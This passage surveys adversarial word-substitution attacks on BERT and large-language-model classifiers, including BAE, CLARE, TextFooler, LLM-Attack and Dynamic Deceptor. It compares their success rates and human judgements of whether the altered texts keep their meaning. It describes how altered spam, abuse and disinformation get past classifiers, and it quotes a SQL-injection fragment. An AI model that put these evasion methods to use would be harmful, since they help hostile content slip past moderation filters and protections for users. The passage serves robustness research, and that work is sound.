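BAE masks the word and uses BERT to predict substitutes. For the restaurant review, it gives BERT "The food was really" followed by a blank and takes the 50 most probable words. It then removes stop words, words that are a different part of speech from "good" and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. It also removes any candidate that makes the sentence-encoder similarity between the new text and the original fall below 0.8. It chooses among the remaining words by the same rule as TextFooler.

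Masking hides the original word from BERT, so the candidates are less likely to be synonyms and BAE relies more heavily on its filters. But BAE also makes a new prediction for each word after putting the earlier substitutes in place, so the candidates fit the updated text. Once "good" has become "fine", BAE uses BERT to fill the gap in "The food was ___ fine". BERT-Attack would still use the candidates for "really" that it generated when the last word was "good". BAE's approach requires a separate run of BERT for every word it tries to change.

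No experiment isolates the effect of masking. The CLARE paper comes closest by comparing BERT-Attack, which doesn't mask words, with a version of CLARE limited to masking and replacing them. On AG's News, this version of CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of texts and changed 7.7% of the words, while BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% and changed 7.9%. The two attacks also use different language models and choose where to edit in different ways, so masking by itself may make little difference to the success rate.

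BAE can also insert words. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four modes:

- *Replace* substitutes the word.
- *Insert* leaves the word alone and adds a new one to its left or right.
- *Replace or insert* uses whichever of these works better at each position.
- *Replace and insert* substitutes the word and then adds another beside it.

### BAE's results

The table gives BERT's accuracy on four sentiment datasets.

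| Dataset | Test texts | No attack | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Replace or insert | Replace and insert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 100 | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 100 | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 100 | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| Movie reviews | 1,067 | 85.28% | 30.74% | 44.05% | 32.05% | 20.34% | 19.21% |

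The claim in Garg and Ramakrishnan's abstract that BAE is a stronger attack than earlier work holds for the modes that combine replacement with insertion. Replacement alone, the fairest comparison with TextFooler, was weaker than TextFooler on all four datasets and on two of the three other datasets they tested with BERT. The movie-review result is the most reliable because the other three test sets contain only 100 texts each. Those three also consist of single sentences averaging 10 to 18 words, so the IMDB figures aren't comparable with BERT-Attack's results on full reviews.

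Against the older networks, replacement did better than TextFooler in seven of eight comparisons on the same datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to the parameters that the attacking BERT and the BERT classifier share before fine-tuning. Words that the attacking model predicts for a sentence may change the classifier's internal representation of it only slightly.

Their appendix suggests another explanation. The LSTM and the convolutional network used counter-fitted word vectors, and TextFooler chooses substitutes that are close to the original word in such vectors. Its substitutes would therefore have changed those networks' input very little, which would make TextFooler look unusually weak against them. The BERT classifier doesn't use counter-fitted vectors, so TextFooler wouldn't have this problem there.

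The CLARE paper provides some evidence on the effect of shared parameters. Its attack on a BERT classifier succeeded on 78.4% of texts when BERT proposed the words and 79.1% when a smaller version of RoBERTa did. The attack edited 8.3% of words with BERT, compared with 6.1% with RoBERTa. Sharing parameters may make an attack less efficient, but this result gives little reason to think it makes success much less likely.

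Insertion made the biggest difference to BAE's strength. For 24.3% of all test texts in the movie review data, replacement alone failed but the mode that could replace or insert words succeeded. For only 12.9%, insertion alone failed but the combined mode succeeded. One successful insertion attack turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". Apart from the odd "platform", the new words make the review more positive, so the classifier clearly made a mistake when it changed its label to negative.

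### CLARE's three edits

BAE inserts words only beside a word it has selected for attack, whereas CLARE considers three edits at every position in the text. *Replace* masks a word and fills the gap. *Insert* puts a mask between two words and fills it. *Merge* replaces two neighbouring words with a single mask and fills it. Merging can also delete a word, for instance when the model fills the gap left by "New York" with "York". In the restaurant review, CLARE could merge "The food" into "Everything". Li and colleagues allow merging only within noun phrases because this gives more grammatical results.

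For each masked text $\tilde{x}$, CLARE builds a set of candidates $z$:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z : p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\}$$

Here $p_{\text{MLM}}$ is the language model's probability for the word, $x$ is the original text, and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the text with the gap filled by $z$. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which reuses the three edits, gives CLARE's thresholds as $k = 0.005$ and $\ell = 0.7$. Since the probabilities add up to one, fewer than 200 words can pass the first threshold at any position. Unlike a fixed $K$, a probability threshold allows many candidates where many words fit the context and few where one word is much more likely than the rest.

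CLARE tests the candidates on the target classifier to find the most damaging edit at each position. It then applies these edits, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes or it reaches the maximum number of edits. Because CLARE ranks positions by the effect of their best available edit, its ranking is closer to that of PWWS than to those of BERT-Attack or BAE.

The table gives the results on AG's News. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing. The original articles had a perplexity of 62.8.

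| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a fluency filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The second row shows the results when Li and colleagues used GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to keep only the most fluent fifth of TextFooler's synonym candidates. The success rate fell by more than half, and the texts were still less fluent than BERT-Attack's.

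These success rates are far below the 88.7% and 86.7% calculated from the BERT-Attack paper's figures for the same dataset. Li and colleagues applied their own similarity check to every attack. It compares only about 15 words around each edit, so a bad substitution lowers the score more than it would in a comparison of whole texts. They also left punctuation in the texts because they found that removing it makes a classifier more vulnerable. On Yelp, TextFooler did better than BERT-Attack, succeeding on 77.0% of texts compared with 71.8%. BERT-Attack's small lead over TextFooler therefore seems to depend on the settings.

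Li and colleagues also tested CLARE with parts removed. On AG's News, it succeeded on 68.1% of texts using only insertions, 66.7% using only replacements and 47.2% using only merges. Removing the similarity constraint, which uses a sentence encoder, raised the full attack's success rate from 79.1% to 82.4%. Removing the minimum probability instead, which requires words to suit their context, raised it to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled to 162.8 and similarity fell to 0.61. The minimum probability therefore limits CLARE's success rate much more than the similarity constraint does.

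CLARE took about seven seconds per news article with the smaller RoBERTa and about 17 seconds with BERT. BERT-Attack's 16 seconds were for full IMDB reviews, which are several times longer than these articles.

### The authors' checks with human readers

All three groups asked people to label altered texts without seeing the classifier's answer. The BAE figures are averages over three sentiment datasets.

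| Attack | Texts | Originals labelled correctly | Altered texts labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB reviews | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | MNLI sentence pairs | 90% | 70% |
| BAE, replace | Three sentiment datasets | 93% | 85% |
| BAE, replace and insert | Three sentiment datasets | 93% | 82% |
| TextFooler, in the BAE study | Three sentiment datasets | 93% | 81% |
| CLARE | AG's News | 71% | 68% |
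| TextFooler, in the CLARE study | AG's News | 71% | 70% |

For BERT-Attack, three people judged 100 original and 100 altered texts from each dataset, and Li and colleagues took the majority label. The six-point fall on IMDB could easily be due to chance in samples this small, but the 20-point fall on MNLI could not. Li and colleagues explain that MNLI pairs share many words, so changing one of them makes the relation between the sentences harder to judge. BERT-Attack also filters out antonyms only for sentiment classification, which may have contributed to the fall on MNLI.

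In one BERT-Attack example, the premise is "Some rooms have balconies", the hypothesis is that all of the rooms do, and the correct label is contradiction. Replacing "some" with "many" changed the classifier's prediction to neutral. Strictly speaking, neither premise rules out the hypothesis, so the right label depends on how a reader interprets each word. In a film review, changing "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it" is clumsy but leaves the opinion clear. On a five-point scale, readers rated the grammar of the altered IMDB reviews 3.7, compared with 3.9 for the originals, and that of the altered MNLI texts 3.6, compared with 4.0.

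BAE's main advantage over TextFooler was that its texts seemed more natural. Three people rated texts from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly original). On two of the datasets, the original texts averaged 4.26 and 4.35, while TextFooler's averaged 3.17 and 3.41. BAE's texts averaged 3.91 and 3.89 when it only replaced words, and 3.71 and 3.76 when it also inserted them.

In BAE's attacks on the BERT movie-review classifier, the sentence encoder gave average similarity scores of 0.87 for replacement alone, 0.92 for replacement with insertion and 0.96 for insertion alone. On every dataset, it scored replacement with insertion higher on average than replacement alone, although human readers found the texts with both changes less natural and labelled fewer of them correctly. Insertion keeps all the original words in their original order, which probably explains the high scores. Garg and Ramakrishnan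 conclude that the encoder is a poor measure of whether a text has kept its meaning.

An insertion can change a text's correct label even though it keeps every original word, as CLARE's examples show. DBpedia labels a text about Yellow Rat Bastard, a New York clothing store, as "company". CLARE inserted "Mall" after the name, and the classifier's prediction changed to "building", which is a reasonable label for the edited text.

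In the CLARE study, crowd workers compared 300 pairs of altered news articles. They judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56% of responses and TextFooler's in 16%. For fluency and grammar, the figures were 42% and 9%, and most of the remaining responses were neutral. Despite these preferences, the workers labelled CLARE's articles no more accurately than TextFooler's. However, they agreed with the dataset's labels on only 71% of the original articles, partly because categories such as business and technology overlap, so the labelling test was unlikely to detect a modest loss of meaning.

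### Newer ways of choosing substitutes

Some recent attacks have returned to synonym lists. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that process both images and text, criticises masked language models for choosing words by context alone. It takes its substitutes from counter-fitted vectors and uses BERT-Attack's method only for words that the vectors don't cover. Li and colleagues proposed a similar combination for short texts. However, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that word swaps guided by a masked model are much more readable than gradient-guided ones and still succeed.

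Unlike BERT, a large language model can follow an instruction to suggest synonyms. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese chat model, to propose up to 15 synonyms for each important word, given the sentence it appears in. Their attack, LLM-Attack, leaves names and pronouns unchanged, changes at most 40% of the words and requires a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9. They also ran TextFooler and BAE against the same BERT classifiers, first with those attacks' usual constraints and then with LLM-Attack's.

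| Attack | Movie reviews | IMDB | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler, usual constraints | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, same constraints as LLM-Attack | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, usual constraints | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, same constraints as LLM-Attack | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under equal constraints, LLM-Attack succeeded more often than BAE but less often than TextFooler on every dataset. However, two readers correctly labelled 89.1% of its texts, close to the 90.2% for the originals, compared with 78.3% for TextFooler and 77.2% for BAE. They suspected a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 39.1% of BAE's and 56.5% of TextFooler's. The sample was probably small, since all of these percentages are consistent with 92 judgements, or 46 texts read by two people.

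A language model given no feedback from the target does much worse. PromptAttack, another method from 2023, prompts a language model to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase a text. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested it on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, used as classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts, even with its quality filters switched off. A similar baseline in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) prompts a model to replace words with synonyms and repeats the request up to twenty times if the label doesn't change.

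Sultana and colleagues' own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses feedback to revise a text. One language model explains why the target gave the text its label, a second writes instructions for changing the label, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. The process runs for up to eight rounds and needs only the predicted label. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the task, at an average cost of 7 cents per text. A simpler version, in which one model performs most of these steps, cost 1.5 cents per text and succeeded on 25% to 92%.

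Dynamic Deceptor rewrites freely instead of substituting words, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with BERT-Attack's. It also relies on a language model to judge similarity, which can fail much as a sentence encoder can. When Llama-3-70B was the judge on spam, the simpler version often produced much shorter texts that kept only fragments of the message, and Llama still rated them as highly similar. A shortened spam message that no longer advertises anything may not be spam, so the target classifier could be right to let it through.

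Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, returned to BERT but trained it for the attack. They adjusted about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters, rewarding it for substitutions that lowered the target classifier's confidence, so the attack can learn which substitutions work against that particular classifier. On MNLI, a BERT classifier's accuracy was 0.9% under this attack, compared with 7.9% under BERT-Attack, and the attack changed 3.2% of the text instead of 8.8%. It used 15 queries per text, not counting those made during training.

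Training accounts for only part of the improvement, because Chen and colleagues' attack already reduced accuracy to 3.0% with an untrained BERT. Much of the rest may come from looser constraints. The attack can substitute any token, the training reward in these experiments ignored similarity, and the result doesn't have to be grammatical. In one example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", giving "peopleg". The correct label is unchanged, so the classifier did make an error, but the edit is a typo like those DeepWordBug makes, and a spell-checker might well undo it.

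## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

An attack truly succeeds only if the altered text has the same correct label as the original. The researchers who built the baseline attacks checked this with small panels of readers, and the results were mostly reassuring. Later researchers used more texts, asked different questions and reached much less favourable conclusions.

### Four kinds of constraint

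In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on an altered text into four kinds. They illustrate each kind with an edit to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the constraint.

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | The text still means the same thing | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
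| Grammar | The edit adds no errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with more garbling elsewhere |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an edit | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The last edit keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows Shakespeare would notice "gonna", which was first recorded in 1806.

Different attackers need their altered texts to meet different constraints. A student trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing a pirated PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't care. DeepWordBug allows misspellings but limits the edit distance, while the synonym attacks are designed to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion.

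None of the four is the correct label, which *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate requirement alongside meaning and fluency.

Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler produced texts that violated its own constraints. In one movie review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable for the new text. In other examples, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction".

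### How readers rated the texts

To measure how common such failures are, Morris and colleagues took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the changed characters highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues proposed that a valid adversarial example should average at least 4, meaning "agree".

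TextFooler's altered texts from attacks on BERT averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues on an LSTM averaged 2.70. On this scale, the workers were unsure whether TextFooler's texts kept their meaning and leaned towards disagreeing that the genetic attack's texts did.

Jin and colleagues' judges had given TextFooler's movie reviews a similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Part of the gap probably comes from the question the judges were asked. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Highlighting the changes may lower ratings, since it draws attention to differences that an ordinary reader, who never sees the original, would miss. The workers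 also disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program that applies thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, the number of times "a" or "an" came before a plural rose from 20 to 294, and the number of wrong verb forms after "to", as in "want to knew", rose from 2 to 123.

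To test whether the altered text looked suspicious, the evaluation had workers read a shuffled mix of original movie reviews and TextFooler's versions and guess which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered reviews, so 43% passed as real, and they wrongly flagged 19% of the originals.

### A stricter version of TextFooler

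Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints until readers approved of the results. They called the new attack TFAdjusted. It searches in the same way as TextFooler but has three stricter rules:

- The original word and its substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in the counter-fitted vectors. Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, lower than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper.
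- The original and altered texts must have a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.98.
- LanguageTool must find no new errors.

They chose the first threshold by asking workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. With that threshold fixed, they generated texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the texts had kept their meaning.

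The table compares TextFooler with TFAdjusted, both attacking BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, out of 5 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Movie reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | Not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | Not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Workers also found the new movie reviews harder to spot, with their accuracy falling from 69.2% to 58.8%.

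Removing one rule at a time shows which of them weakened the attack most.

| Rules in force | IMDB | Yelp | Movie reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

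The word threshold had by far the largest effect because it leaves the attack so few substitutes. Berger and colleagues counted fewer than one permitted substitute per word, on average, at a minimum similarity of 0.9, so there are many words the attack can't change. The sentence threshold did much less on its own. On IMDB, TFAdjusted without the word threshold succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even though the altered review still had to score at least 0.98. One bad substitution in a 200-word review probably changes the vector for the whole text very little.

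Morris and colleagues set TFAdjusted's thresholds at the point where the average rating was high enough, which also excludes good substitutions that score lower. TFAdjusted's success rate on movie reviews, 10.6% against TextFooler's 86.6%, therefore does not mean that only about one in eight of TextFooler's successes was genuine. In one review, TextFooler changed BERT's label from negative to positive by replacing "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film". That substitution seems fair, but TFAdjusted found no attack on the same review.

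The attacks that still succeed under the stricter rules are good evidence of real classifier errors. For example, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films".

### What a sentence encoder misses

TextFooler checks altered texts with a sentence encoder, but removing this check made little difference in Jin and colleagues' tests. One reason, reported by Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, is that the attack follows the TextFooler paper's pseudocode and compares each new text only with the version just before the edit, so the text can drift away from the original.

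The geometry shows how far. TextFooler's threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.878, which corresponds to an angle of 28.6° between two text vectors. If each of $k$ edits turned the vector by that angle in the same direction, the similarity to the original would be

$$\cos(k \times 28.6^\circ)$$

or 0.54 after two edits and 0.07 after three. Real edits won't line up so neatly, but the check doesn't rule this out.

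Hauser and colleagues changed the check so that it always used the original text, then tried several thresholds. They attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, limiting the Yelp reviews to those under 80 words.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG's News | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
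| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Correcting the comparison cut the success rate on AG's News from 85.0% to 25.0% without changing either threshold. Much of TextFooler's reported success on these datasets therefore depends on an implementation detail that lets altered texts drift from the originals.

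A correct comparison still leaves the encoder's own mistakes. The version of BAE that Hauser and colleagues ran required a sentence similarity of 0.936, the highest minimum of the four attacks they compared, but human raters gave its substitutions the lowest scores for preserving meaning. Its masked language model often suggests words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. When Hauser and colleagues also required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BAE's success rate on AG's News fell from 14.3% to 0.3%. BERT-Attack's fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, and that of PWWS from 65.0% to 16.4%. (This filter suits TextFooler, which already draws its substitutes from the same word vectors, so it may reject some good synonyms that the other attacks find elsewhere.)

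Across 400 substitutions from the four attacks, people were more likely to accept an edit when either the word similarity or the sentence similarity was higher. But TFAdjusted's similarity threshold of 0.98 and TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 are on different scales because the two attacks use different encoders. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores correlate at 0.78 with human judgements on a standard similarity benchmark. TFAdjusted uses a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, and Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.87 for a model of that kind.

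Benchmark correlations may also overstate how well an encoder works during an attack, because the attack doesn't give it typical sentences. The attack searches for a text that the target classifier gets wrong and the encoder accepts, and it can find one by exploiting an error in the encoder. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the constraints directly to find out how reliable they are.

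Using a language model as the judge raises the same difficulty. Checks by two other models removed about half of the successes in Lan and colleagues' tests, but the judge in Sultana and colleagues' spam experiments accepted fragments of messages. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary text is weak evidence that it will agree with them on texts that an attack has selected.

### Preserving the meaning and preserving the label

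Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT don't preserve meaning, the highest estimate of this share. They rated individual substitutions and used the ratings to calculate the figure for whole texts.

Hauser and colleagues collected 100 substitutions from each of the four attacks and showed each one in an 11-word fragment. Crowd workers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Workers also rated 100 word pairs without context. In a first trial, many workers agreed that "good" and "bad" were interchangeable, so the researchers added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether the words fit the same sentence.

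| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's score fell by more than a point when the workers saw the context. Its WordNet synonyms often relate to a sense of the original word that doesn't fit the sentence.

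Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid, which they define as an average rating of at least 5, or "somewhat agree". If $q$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then the share of valid attacks is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

With $q = 0.24$, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one substitution, 6% after two and 1.4% after three. Averaged over the number of edits each attack actually made, the chance was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

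The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, since readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each is acceptable alone. But valid substitutions may also cluster, which would raise the share of valid attacks, because some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have few. In the extreme case where each text's substitutions are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. The 4% estimate is therefore uncertain, though even 24% would be low.

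A more serious objection is that an adversarial example only needs to keep its correct label, and a review can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously negative. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested this in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by asking 378 people to label original and altered reviews as positive or negative. The texts were at most 50 words long and came from IMDB, Yelp and a set of movie reviews. Nine attacks were used to alter reviews so that they would fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives results for six of the nine.

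| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers gave the original label to TextFooler's texts nearly as often as to the unaltered texts, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With BAE and CLARE, they gave the original label only slightly more often than chance. These two attacks produced some of the least suspicious texts, so a fluent text doesn't necessarily keep its original label.

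The figures also allow a rough correction to a reported success rate. Let $a$ be the share of altered texts to which readers give the original label, $h$ the same share for unaltered texts, and $g$ the chance that a reader gives the original label to a text that has lost it. The share $v$ of altered texts that keep their label is then

$$v = \frac{a - g}{h - g}$$

If a text that loses its label always takes the opposite one, and readers are as accurate as before, $g$ is about 0.11. If the text becomes too confused to have a label, readers guess and $g$ is 0.5. With these two values of $g$ as limits, the share of successes that are genuine is 93% to 96% for TextFooler, 54% to 77% for BERT-Attack, and 14% to 57% for BAE. Each attack received roughly 210 judgements, so the percentages in the table have a sampling error of five to seven points, and these estimates have a larger one.

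BAE did far worse here than in Garg and Ramakrishnan's own study, where readers labelled BAE's texts slightly more accurately than TextFooler's. Different software may partly explain this. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the attacks from the TextAttack library, and Hauser and colleagues, who used the same library, mention no antonym filter in their description of its version of BAE.

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give the text. The claim about labels has held up much better than the other two, at least for sentiment. There is less evidence for other tasks, where a small change of meaning matters more. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied only sentiment, and Morris and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the altered sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI.

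Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts. That figure may be too high for typical attacks, because heavier editing aroused more suspicion and Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included similar numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts, with up to 40% of words changed. Heavier editing had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label. Participants were most suspicious of texts they rated "not clear", suspecting 86.8% of them, compared with 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

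Their results also cast doubt on using software to check grammar. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who saw both versions thought the attack had added errors to 40.6%. As the number of edits rose, LanguageTool found more errors but participants reported fewer. A text that passes TFAdjusted's grammar check may therefore still look wrong to a reader.

### Whether the edits have to be subtle

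Many researchers assume that people shouldn't notice an attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that misspelled or ungrammatical texts are poorly suited to attacking a real system, because both people and grammar checkers can spot them. It accepts such texts only for making a classifier more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls imperceptibility necessary and explains that researchers enforce it with automatic measures because human checks are slow and expensive.

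Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, disagree that the changes must go unnoticed. Someone who posts abuse online wants to get past the filter and wants the victim to understand the message, but doesn't care if the victim notices some odd spelling. In one of their examples, PWWS changed "the toaster" in an offensive message to "the wassailer", and the message no longer made sense. A real attacker would more likely put a space in the middle of the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

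They therefore consider it more important for an attacker to fool the detector, preserve the harmful meaning and use few queries than to make small edits or write well. They also argue that tests should let the attacker see only the detector's predicted labels.

ROCKET is designed to imitate real attackers. It adds distracting words to a message, then inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters at random until the classifier's label changes. Human annotators judged whether the altered texts kept their harmful meaning. A score of 2 means that all the texts in the sample did.

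| Attack | Toxic messages | Disinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| DeepWordBug, heavier setting | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0.45 |

BERT-Attack succeeded on 94.6% of texts in a set of computer-generated fake reviews, more than any of the other attacks except ROCKET. But its low score for preserving meaning on disinformation suggests that many of those successes were useless to an attacker. TextFooler preserved meaning much better on disinformation than on toxic messages. In an abusive message, the filter often relies on the insults themselves, so replacing them probably removes the abuse. Heavier misspelling can hide an insult from readers as well as from the filter, which may be why DeepWordBug's score fell.

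Dyrmishi and colleagues put more weight on natural writing than Chen and colleagues do. They point out that a recipient may delete a phishing email with awkward vocabulary even if it gets past the filter. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different attacks. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the right criteria depend on the threat. An abuser needs to be understood, while a fraudster also needs to be believed. Neither attacker benefits from a text that has lost its meaning, so both groups of researchers would reject most of BERT-Attack's successes on toxic messages.

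Chen and colleagues also distinguish security from other uses of adversarial examples. Small, careful edits make sense for testing how a classifier handles varied wording or for collecting extra training texts. They consider synonym attacks useful for those purposes if the altered texts are good enough, but unrealistic as a model of what attackers do.

### Tasks where similar texts aren't equivalent

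Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the classifier's task. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attacks classifiers by inserting whole phrases, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". In a film review, an extra phrase like this rarely affects the sentiment. But if the task is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases, adding the phrase to only one of them may stop them from being paraphrases. AdvExpander therefore expands only the parts that two matching texts share, and inserts the same words in both. If the two texts didn't already match, it can expand just one. These rules protect the label without a similarity score, although inserting several words changes each text more than substituting a synonym would.

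Web requests are a more extreme case. A browser contacts a website by sending an HTTP request, which contains an address and a set of named values called parameters. An attacker can hide a command in a parameter. The fragment `'a='a`, for example, can turn a password check in a database query into a condition that is always true. In *WADBERT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a BERT-based classifier that labels requests as harmless or malicious, and test it with the standard text attacks on two datasets.

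| Attack | Success, CSIC2010 | Similarity | Success, SR-BH2020 | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 15.8% | 0.92 | 18.6% | 0.96 |
| BERT-Attack | 16.6% | 0.92 | 26.5% | 0.97 |
| BAE, replace | 20.7% | 0.87 | 22.9% | 0.96 |
| CLARE | 24.5% | 0.84 | 31.3% | 0.96 |

The similarities are averages from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and most are high. Luo and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee that an altered request still follows the rules of HTTP or still carries out its attack. Removing one quotation mark from a database command can disable it, and the similarity score may not reflect the change because the encoder was trained on ordinary sentences. On SR-BH2020, CLARE changed an average of 28% of the words in a request, and the average similarity was still 0.96. If an edit disables the malicious command, a classifier that labels the request harmless may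 be right, so these success rates are upper limits on the share of genuine errors.

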